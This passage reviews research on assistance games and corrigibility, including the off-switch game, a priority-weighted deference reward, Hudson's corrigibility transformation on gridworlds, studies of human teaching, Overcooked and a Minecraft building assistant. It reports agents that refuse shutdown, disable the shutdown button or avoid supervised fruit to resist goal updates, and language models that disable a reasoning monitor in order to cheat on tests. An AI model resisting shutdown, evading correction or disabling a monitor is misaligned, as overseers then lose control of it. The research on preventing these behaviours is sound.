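| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal assistant always waits and the pair earns 1. If she sees the full number, the optimal assistant runs code A at once and waits only with code B, and the pair earns 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always waited. With the extra information, the pair can avoid only the one disastrous combination, but this requires the assistant to leave her out of the decision when the code is A.

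Other examples show that an assistant may wait less when it has less information. Allowing it to send one more message can even change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. So a designer can't assume that more openness will increase deference, although more openness never lowers the reward under optimal play.

The assistant increases the human's reward by bypassing her, but Garber and colleagues argue that a reward function may not capture everything she cares about, so a designer may want to give up some reward to keep her in control. In the file-deletion game without communication, this means giving up 0.75 points out of 1.75.

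They leave open how common such cases are in practice. With two observations per player there are only 9 × 4 = 36 pairs of deterministic policies, so a researcher could solve thousands of random games of this size. The researcher could then count how often the best assistant bypasses the human, and measure how much reward the pair would lose if the assistant always waited.

### Rewarding deference itself

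In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the assistant's willingness to wait doesn't depend on what it thinks it will learn from the human. Its reward is a weighted sum of five separate parts, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects.
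5. Doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In the file-deletion game, where the task is worth between −5 and 5, weights such as 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 can satisfy the theorem's conditions. An assistant with legacy code then gains 1.5 points on the task by running it immediately, but loses 46 points for deference. Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant always waits in the one-round game, regardless of who knows what or how often the human errs.

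This answers Garber and colleagues' examples without necessarily lowering the reward. In Nayebi's version of the game, the assistant can send messages. Even if it has to wait and may say only true things, it can tell the human which type of code it has. If she uses this information, the pair earns a reward of 2.

It also answers part of Carey's objection. A sign error in the task reward can't outweigh deference as long as the faulty reward stays within the bounds the designer assumed. But an error in the part that rewards deference could still be disastrous. Nayebi extends the theorem to parts the assistant has learned imperfectly, with a limit on the chance of a violation that grows in proportion to the size of the errors.

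The assistant waits because its reward function favors waiting, so a simulation of the one-round game would mainly check the arithmetic. It is harder to determine whether training can produce an assistant with these five priorities, and the paper reports no experiment on this. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are separate properties, because an assistant can always obey the switch and still do more harm than good if the person in charge of it doesn't use it well.

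### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) also builds deference into the reward and tests the result on grids. It starts from a world like the off-switch one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, except that the agent may be able to refuse the shutdown signal. An agent that can refuse walks straight to its target and refuses the signal. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent first presses the button that disables the signal. If the designer rewards the agent for accepting, it may keep returning to the tile where the signal can be sent until it receives one.

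Hudson's method has two steps. First, every action comes in two versions, one that rejects any shutdown signal and one that accepts it. Since rejecting costs nothing, the agent no longer has a reason to go out of its way to disable the signal. Then the designer replaces the reward with

R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ · [i = 1]

Here a_0 is the version of an action that rejects signals, and a_1 is the version that accepts them. Q(s, a_0) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it rejected the signal, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives R_C when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and ignores all later rewards. So it chooses its route as if it could never be shut down, but still accepts shutdown.

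Hudson's grid experiment used a target worth 32, a discount factor of 0.95, a 90% chance of a signal and a δ of 8. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and pressing the button adds four. If each route is treated as a single choice, the values are:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, reject the signal | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct, accept the signal | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, reject the signal | 15.6 | 15.6 |
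| Button first, accept the signal | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the best choice is to go straight to the target and reject the signal, and an agent that can't reject signals prefers the button. The best choice under the transformed goal is also to go straight to the target, but to accept the signal.

The method works for nearly any goal and doesn't require the agent to know or learn what people want. Hudson counts this as an advantage over the off-switch game, in which the assistant must already be trying to serve the human. But it also means the experiments don't test value learning. The agent is corrigible because of how the designer built its reward. The signals on the grid are random and carry no information about what the human wants, so the off-switch theorem gives no reason to accept them. An agent with this reward would also accept shutdown from a human who was wrong nine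 times out of ten, so its curve would be flat instead of switching at e = 0.4.

### Two kinds of shutdown tile

The first experiment had two tiles, each with its own button. One was a designated channel, through which the agent should accept shutdown. The other was undesignated, like a fault or an intruder, and the agent couldn't refuse its signal. The agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one alone, and shut down if the designated one sent a signal.

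Hudson compared the transformed agent with four others that used the same learning method, known as actor-critic. One had no changes, two received an extra reward of 2 or 128 for accepting a designated shutdown, and one could not refuse. All of them first practised on 512 episodes that showed good routes and rejected every signal, then trained on 1,024 episodes of their own. With both tiles active, the percentages over 64 training runs were:

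| Agent | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Pressed its button | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 87.5 |
| Extra reward of 2 | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 85.9 |
| Extra reward of 128 | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 | 85.9 |
| Cannot refuse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 48.4 |
| Transformed | 89.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 10.9 |

The tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, so an acceptance rate of 89.1% is close to the maximum. When only the undesignated tile was active, the transformed agent reached the target in every run, which would have been very unlikely unless it disabled that tile. The agent is therefore corrigible only through channels the designer has designated.

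The agent that couldn't refuse is the most informative baseline. Losing that option led it to disable the switch, as Hudson's argument predicts.

The agent with the extra reward of 128 is a poor baseline because it hadn't learned its own task. Accepting the signal was worth about 0.9 × 128 = 115 points before discounting, compared with at most 32 for the target, yet the agent accepted in only 9.4% of runs. An optimal agent with this reward would have accepted, and might have returned to the tile if no signal came. This agent failed because it had too little training or because it had practiced refusing early on. The transformed agent's task was easier to learn because it received its bonus at every step where it chose to accept, whether or not a signal came. Training all five agents for longer would make the comparison fairer.

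### Picking fruit

In the second experiment, the signal changed the agent's goal instead of shutting it down. The agent earned 1 point for each fruit, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it sent an update signal 90% of the time. An agent that accepted the update switched to picking only ripe fruit. The agent was meant to pick fruit regardless of supervision and accept any update.

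After 32 training runs per agent, Hudson tested each on 1,024 random boards for 32 steps. The extra rewards for accepting were 1 and 64 this time. The percentages of accepted updates at three densities of fruit were:

| Agent | 60% of tiles | 40% of tiles | 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Extra reward of 1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Cannot refuse | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
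| Extra reward of 64 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Transformed | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |

Again, the agent that couldn't refuse protected its goal in another way, by avoiding supervised fruit. It picked fewer than one per board on average, while the standard agent picked about eight. Avoiding supervised fruit also reduced its harvest of ripe fruit from about eight to about five. This kind of resistance would be hard to notice outside a simulation, because the agent never disobeys and only stays away from places where someone might correct it.

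The large reward worked much better here than on the shutdown grid, and on boards with plentiful fruit it almost matched the transformation. Hudson thinks it fell behind on sparser boards because the agent encountered the reward too rarely to learn from it.

Neither grid includes the difficult case where an agent prevents shutdown while pursuing its task. The transformation only removes the agent's incentive to do worse on its original goal in order to prevent shutdown. An easy way to test this limit would be to move the button onto the shortest route to the target, where the transformed agent would press it on the way. Carey's assistant that gains slightly by going round its off switch would still do so after the transformation, because that route is better under its original goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as an unintended side effect, and advises designers to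 make sure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off under its original goal.

### From the grid to a prompt

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models. Each model received programming problems whose tests it could pass only by cheating, and the prompt told it to cheat. A separate model monitored the reasoning of the model being tested and would block the code if it detected a plan to cheat. The models could disable this monitor by writing one line to a settings file. When their stated goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled it 73% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the corrigibility transformation, the figure fell to 1%, while the models cheated about as often as before.

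This is a much weaker test of the method than the grids. In the grids, Hudson trained the agents on the transformed reward, with a calculated Q and a bonus for accepting. The language models received no training and no reward. Their prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop to 1% may show only that they followed a direct instruction. The obvious control would be a prompt that kept the original goal and added "do not disable the monitor". If that also reduced the figure to about 1%, the experiment would provide no evidence that the transformation itself had any effect.

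## Replacing the simulated human with real people

An assistant can learn more from each of a person's actions by assuming the person is teaching it, but only if that is true. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the assistant is wrong about this. They proved a theorem, ran a simulation and then repeated the comparison with recordings of real people.

Their introductory example is a path beside a lawn. The assistant knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to find out whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal human uses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the assistant is undecided and sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal assistant lowers its belief that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic assistant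 lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just going somewhere, the pragmatic assistant may be certain of something false. The literal assistant makes a milder mistake with a teacher, ending up only two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden when it could have been certain.

### Four pairings and a short proof

There are two kinds of human and two kinds of assistant, which makes four pairings. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff, each pairing in this list does at least as well as the next:

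1. Pedagogic human with pragmatic assistant
2. Pedagogic human with literal assistant
3. Literal human with literal assistant
4. Literal human with pragmatic assistant

The proof takes three steps. The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic assistant is, by definition, the best response to the pedagogic human. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well as a literal one when paired with a literal assistant, though she need not be the best possible teacher. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal assistant is the best response to the literal human.

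The assistant has the wrong model of the human in the second and fourth pairings, so mistaking a teacher for a literal human never gives a lower payoff than mistaking a literal human for a teacher. The payoff can be total reward or the probability that the assistant identifies the right reward.

This doesn't settle which assistant to build, because a designer chooses the assistant and not the human. A pragmatic assistant gains something with people who teach and loses something with people who don't, and the theorem leaves open which amount is larger. In the block-building game, both amounts depend on b, the assistant's initial belief in shape A. If the players are perfectly rational and b is below 1/3, the average rewards (out of 2) are:

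| b | Literal assistant, either human | Pragmatic assistant, pedagogic human | Pragmatic assistant, literal human | Share of teachers at which the assistants tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 2 | 1.05 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 2 | 1.30 | 14% |

At b = 0.3, expecting a teacher helps if more than one person in seven is teaching, but at b = 0.05 it helps only if almost everyone is. A designer therefore needs to know how many people actually teach.

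### Sixty people on coloured tiles

The recordings came from *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a study of how people teach by demonstration. Sixty online participants moved around small grids containing orange, purple and cyan tiles and a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible rewards. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned a two-cent bonus for each point.

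One group just collected points. The other group was also told that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus. The teaching group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once. Someone who takes the shortest route across orange tiles shows that orange is safe but may reveal little about purple and cyan.

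Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic assistant infer from these demonstrations which of the eight rewards was the true one. The literal assistant assumed a Boltzmann-rational human. The pragmatic assistant assumed a human who earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus of κ times the increase in a literal assistant's belief in the true reward. If κ were 10, a step that raised this belief from 0.25 to 0.5 would earn a bonus of 2.5 points. Both human models used settings that earlier work had fitted to human demonstrations.

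With simulated teachers, the pragmatic assistant identified the reward almost every time, and the literal one less than 90% of the time. With real people, the order of the first two pairings was reversed:

| Rank | Simulated teachers | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant, people teaching |
| Second | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant, people teaching |
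| Third | – | Literal assistant, people not teaching |
| Fourth | – | Pragmatic assistant, people not teaching |

As predicted, the literal assistant did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic assistant did with people who weren't. But when people were teaching, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that pragmatic interpretation hurts when people teach. Still, the clear advantage that pragmatic interpretation had in simulation didn't appear with real people.

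The theorem is still true, but its first step requires the pragmatic assistant to be the best response to the human it meets. The assistant in this experiment was the best response to a model of that human.

### Why the pragmatic assistant lost its advantage

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people who were supposed to be teaching behaved literally, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the literal group better, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0% of the teaching group better. When 30% of the simulated teachers behaved literally, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

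People might also switch between the two styles within a demonstration. In a second test, each simulated action came from the pedagogic model with probability α and otherwise from the literal one. The value that best fitted the whole teaching group was α = 0.5, and with that value the pragmatic assistant was still 97% accurate. But the best values for individuals varied widely, with clusters towards 0 and 1. When the simulation gave each person their own α, accuracy fell to 90% again. Averaging over people can therefore hide individual differences that reduce the assistant's accuracy.

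This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

Giving the pragmatic assistant the mixed model didn't help it infer the reward, even though the mixed model predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 improved the predictions a lot, probably because a pure model can assign almost no probability to an ordinary human action. If a pure model gives an action a probability of one in a million, mixing in 1% of a model that gives it a probability of one half raises the probability to about one in 200.

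Milli and Dragan give a small example of how better prediction can fail to improve inference. The assistant's prior assigns equal probability to two goals, A and B. In nine recorded actions, people who wanted A went left twice and to the middle once, and people who wanted B went to the middle twice and right four times. The first model gives the middle a probability of 1/3 under both goals. The second gives it 1/3 under A and 2/3 under B.

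The first model matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine actions four times as likely as the second does. But when it sees someone go to the middle, it can't tell A from B. The second model favours B by two to one, which is right in two of the three cases. The probability of getting all nine goals right, if the assistant guesses in proportion to its belief, is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with the first model and (1/3) · (2/3)² = 0.148 with the second. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the conclusion.)

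The example works because the prior is wrong for this sample, in which B is twice as common as A. With the right prior, the first model would be better at inference as well as prediction. But when both models are wrong, the better predictor can be worse at inference even with the right prior. A model that includes people's habit of walking round a lake on the left will predict many of their steps, but it may not help to infer whether they want gold or wood. An assistant needs a model that is accurate about how people's actions differ with their goals, and a score for predicting actions doesn't measure this directly.

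### Does responsiveness answer the objection?

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) repeated the conclusion that assuming a literal human gives robust inference even when people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if the assistant's model is wrong. They add that this responsiveness reduces the overconfidence seen in literal assistants.

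The first part is correct in their block-building game, where people who want shape A can't get it from a literal assistant if b is 0.2, but can from a pragmatic one. But the table of average rewards shows that literal humans who want B do worse with the pragmatic assistant. Half of them happen to start with a block at the side, and the assistant responds strongly to this unintended cue by completing A. In a one-round game, they have no chance to correct it.

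The claim about overconfidence also depends on the human. On the lawn, the pragmatic assistant was the overconfident one, because it became certain after watching someone who might not have been teaching.

More control is useful only to a person who knows how the assistant will interpret her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used no human data, so they don't show that people have this knowledge. The 2019 experiment suggests that many people lack it, even when they have an incentive to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply therefore doesn't answer the evidence that pragmatic assistants infer real people's goals no better than literal ones.

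The 2019 experiment didn't measure how people adapt to an assistant. The participants demonstrated the task for another person, and never saw an assistant's guess or had a chance to respond to one. In longer interactions, people might learn what a pragmatic assistant takes their actions to mean, and then they would actually have the extra control. A fair test would let the same people play many rounds with each assistant and record how often they get the shape they want in the first, tenth and fiftieth rounds.

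### Overcooked: partners who had never met a person

Good evidence that people adapt to their partners comes from another game, Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version with five kitchens. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a serving counter for 20 points. Both players know the goal, so this isn't an assistance game, but an assistant still has to anticipate what its partner will do.

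At the time, agents trained by playing against copies of themselves had beaten human experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that the method wouldn't transfer to cooperation. In one of their examples, a competitive agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. A cooperative agent expects its partner to help it reach 8 points, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

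The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They trained another agent with a neural network that had learned to imitate people from half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen. A second imitator, trained on the other half, served as the test partner. Using separate recordings made the test less circular, although both imitators were the same type of model.

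The agents trained with each other scored very well together but much worse with the test partner, where they struggled even to match a plain imitator. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better. A wrong model of the human could also hurt performance badly. One planning agent did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the rest. The effect of agent type was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but by the usual conversion it accounted for only about 5% of the variation left after allowing for the kitchen and the player's position. The 224 degrees of freedom also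 show that the analysis counted games rather than people. Only about 20 people played with each agent, and one person's games tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The effect was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In the smallest kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves kept to one route to the serving counter even when their partner was in the way. People worked this out and moved, but the imitator never did. A simulated human with fixed habits can therefore make an inflexible agent look worse than it would be with real people.

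*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, but a person might dislike onions and cook tomato soup. An agent whose training partners had all cooked onion soup spoiled that person's plan. This is close to an assistance game, since the person wants something that the official score leaves out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained with partners who had different habits, such as how they moved round the kitchen. In one kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045), with whom they averaged 3.25.

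By November 2026, agents could do well in this game without any recordings of people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a pool of agents on thousands of randomly generated kitchens and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others, in random order, in two of the original kitchens. The participants scored highest with the new agent and rated it best at adapting to them, although it had not trained in these kitchens and four of the other five agents had.

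Carroll and colleagues had suspected that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, which could suit people better. But none of the six agents in the 2026 experiment had trained on human recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether recordings would have helped further. Assistance games also still need human data. Practice with varied partners can teach an agent to keep out of the way, but in an assistance game the agent also has to know what people with different goals tend to do.

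### A building game with a hidden house

Laidlaw and colleagues took on this harder problem in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. A person has to build a particular house. The assistant can also move around and place or break blocks, but it can't see the plan. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each wrong one.

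The houses came from a collection that people had built for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some out of training to use in the tests. With more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, the assistant can't store a probability for each one. But houses have regular structures, which makes partial knowledge useful. An assistant can dig out the foundations once it has seen their outline, long before it knows where the windows go.

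The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a simulated human trained to imitate people. The averages over 1,000 test games were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

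PPO failed because almost every block the assistant places early in training is wrong, so it learns to place none. The same problem affected the ColorGrid assistants. PPO easily built houses when the goal was known, which shows that the difficulty came from the goal being hidden.

The best version of PPO trained an assistant with no memory, gave it an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, and rewarded it only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this last change could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if the reward were shared.

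Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of a position, and AssistanceZero's also predicts which kind of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the game. For example, if the network predicts with probability 0.7 that a stone block belongs in a cell, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

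Memory is essential to the method. In a smaller test, the complete version built 25.2% of the house, while a version without memory built −0.6%, meaning it slightly set back the building. Tree search was necessary only for training. With search switched off during the tests, the trained network still built 27.3%.

### Eight stand-ins for a human builder

These results came from one simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games with five people to find a model of human behavior that would prepare an assistant for real people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

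They then compared eight models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data. Three imitated people from the recordings of solo games, assisted games or both. The last three combined each imitator with a tree search, which looks for actions that earn more reward but stays close to what the imitator would do. The table shows four of the eight:

| Model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
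|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts a person's actions, here those of people building alone. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.89 means that the model typically assigned the person's next action a probability of about 15%. PPO builds almost perfectly, but it typically assigned that action a probability of about one in 200,000, so it describes people very badly.

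The pure imitator predicted actions best but built much too slowly, because its small errors accumulated and led it into situations it had not been trained on. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its speed close to real people's. The researchers could adjust how closely the search followed the imitator, and they chose a setting that matched human speed even though another setting predicted actions better.

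Finally, they trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The models that combined imitation and search produced the best assistants overall, and those that used no human data produced the worst. As on the coloured tiles, the model that best predicted human actions wasn't the best one to train an assistant with. All the test partners were still simulated, though, and six of the eight were based on the same recordings of five people.

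### Sixteen people build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues next compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation, which they intended as a counterpart to the way companies train coding assistants and chatbots. One assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan. A second version of it trained further on recordings of the experienced player who had helped the builders. With a simulated human, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house. AssistanceZero built 26.0% and reduced the human's building actions by 27%, from 245 to 179.

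The imitation-trained assistant learned from recordings of expert help in only nine games. The researchers made a serious effort to tune this baseline, trying 540 combinations of training settings. But the result doesn't show what imitation could achieve with thousands of expert games.

Sixteen people then took part in the human study, only four more than in the early experiments with computer science students. Each had a different house to build and built it five times. The first time was for practice. After that, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in varying orders. Nobody told them which assistant they had. Their ratings for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

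| Assistant | Average rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response, which follows from treating a correction as evidence about the plan.

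This is the strongest evidence so far that an assistant trained to solve an assistance game can help real people with goals it hasn't seen. AssistanceZero's rating is 1.4 points higher than the imitation-trained assistant's. That difference is nearly five standard errors if we treat the ratings as independent, so it is very unlikely to be luck. It is also about 60% of the difference between the imitation-trained assistant and the expert. However, only one player served as the expert, so the interval around the expert's rating reflects differences between participants, not between experts.

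The study doesn't show that the assistant's behavior matched any particular theorem about optimal play. Nobody knows the optimal policy in this game, and a person may find an assistant helpful whether or not it treats her as a teacher.

### Planning a study with people

In a test of goal inference, the most important thing to record is the true goal behind each action. The assistants on the coloured tiles could be scored only because the experimenters had assigned the rewards. If people choose their own goals, a researcher can ask them to write those goals down beforehand and can check afterwards whether the goals changed.

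The recordings should also include people working with an assistant, because they behave differently when they have help. In the Minecraft game, the imitator trained on both solo and assisted games predicted both kinds better than the imitators trained on only one kind. Once the assistant has improved, the old recordings may no longer represent how people respond to it, so Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games with the current version. Keeping some people entirely out of the training data is also useful, because a model that has seen a person's other games may predict her well but predict strangers poorly.

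A study needs far fewer participants if each one tries every assistant, for the same reason that pairing seeds reduces the number of simulation runs needed. If participants' scores with two assistants have a correlation of 0.5, 15 people who try both give as precise a comparison as 60 who try one each.

When each person plays under every condition, the order matters because people get better with practice. Laidlaw and colleagues used a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. This balances the effect of practice, but it can't remove effects that depend on which condition came before. A mediocre assistant may get a higher rating straight after a useless one. Some instructions also carry over. A person who has just spent ten minutes teaching may keep teaching when asked only to collect points, so separate groups were the right choice for the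 coloured tiles. Separate groups are also safer when people adapt to one partner's habits and keep playing that way in the next game.

A small study can detect large effects. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, a study of 16 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.75 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 200 people.

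Sixteen people are also far too few to rule out rare failures. If none of them sees the assistant do something harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 17% of users, at 95% confidence. Simulated humans are useful here because a researcher can run millions of games to look for failures, then recreate the worst situations with a few real people.

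## Judging how far a result carries to deployed systems

A theorem about assistance games describes the best pair of policies in a particular game. Most AI assistants in use today are language models, and companies don't build them by solving such a game, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It may still be a useful guide, depending on which of its assumptions hold for these assistants.

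### What companies train a language model to do

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual training procedure. A model first learns to predict text. People then rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method skips the reward model and learns from the comparisons directly.

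Developers who train a reward model infer what people want from their choices, as in an assistance game. But the model typically gives each answer a single score, with no measure of uncertainty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that if people make mistakes, an assistant defers to them only if it represents its own uncertainty, so single predictions aren't enough.

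In the off-switch example, an assistant that kept only the action's average value of 2 would expect 2(1 − e) from waiting for a human with error rate e. That is less than 2 for any e above zero, so it would never wait for a fallible human. The assistant with the full belief about the action's value waited at any error rate below 0.4.

The rankings can also mislead. Developers usually make people choose between two answers, even when they can't say which is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently the next time. In the off-switch game, the assistant has less reason to wait for a human who seems to make mistakes.

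The trained model may not pursue the shared reward either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that approval ratings tend to neglect what happens after each decision. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that current training methods often produce assistants that finish tasks themselves when they should leave important decisions to the person. A language model may still accept shutdown, but the explanation would have to come from something else in its training, not from the off-switch theorem.

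### Unlisted goals, wrong priors and unseen actions

In most tests, the assistant starts with a complete list of possible goals. The door board had three and the coloured tiles had eight. Even in the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, every goal has the same known format, a type of block for each cell.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that designers can't list in advance every goal a person might express in conversation. In their example, a person asks for cake ingredients, then says she wants a vanilla cake for 12, then rules out dairy, and later names particular brands. She may not have had all these preferences when she started talking.

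Ma and colleagues therefore replace θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow and shrink during the conversation. A language model proposes candidate sets, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, this method served users' wishes better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly. However, the extended game, though more realistic, lacks the guarantees of the original. Exact inference in it is intractable, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that their method is optimal or that it converges.

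The theorems also assume that the assistant's initial probabilities are correct. Suppose 40% of people in the block-building game want shape A, but the designer of a literal assistant sets its initial probability for A to 10%. The assistant will always complete shape B, and literal humans will earn 1.2 out of 2 on average, instead of the 1.4 they would earn if the probability were correct. A company has to estimate the initial probabilities from its users, whose goals may change.

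The assistant in the original game sees everything the human does, but a chat assistant usually sees only what people type. If a user rewrites code the assistant wrote and doesn't mention it, the assistant misses the best evidence about what she wanted.

### When every user has an assistant

The original game has only one human. Suppose two people share a computer that has time for one more job. The first person's job is worth 3 and the second's is worth 1. If each person has a perfectly loyal assistant, both assistants will try to claim the slot. If each succeeds half the time, the average total value is 2, while a single assistant serving both people would run the first person's job, for a total of 3.

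Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these two arrangements using five language models and 77 scenarios. In one arrangement, a coordinator served all the users. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The scenarios covered researchers sharing a budget for AI use, developers merging code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips. For two Claude models, the average results in the first three settings were:

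| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic (% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the agent ordered in only 47–67% of cases.

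Much of this loss came from poor coordination, whereas the loss in the two-job example came from conflicting goals. When the teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed and still didn't book a same-day appointment. When the researchers told the teams to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish booking before ending a call, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' scores. The experiment therefore measures how badly these models coordinate by default, not an unavoidable loss from having separate assistants.

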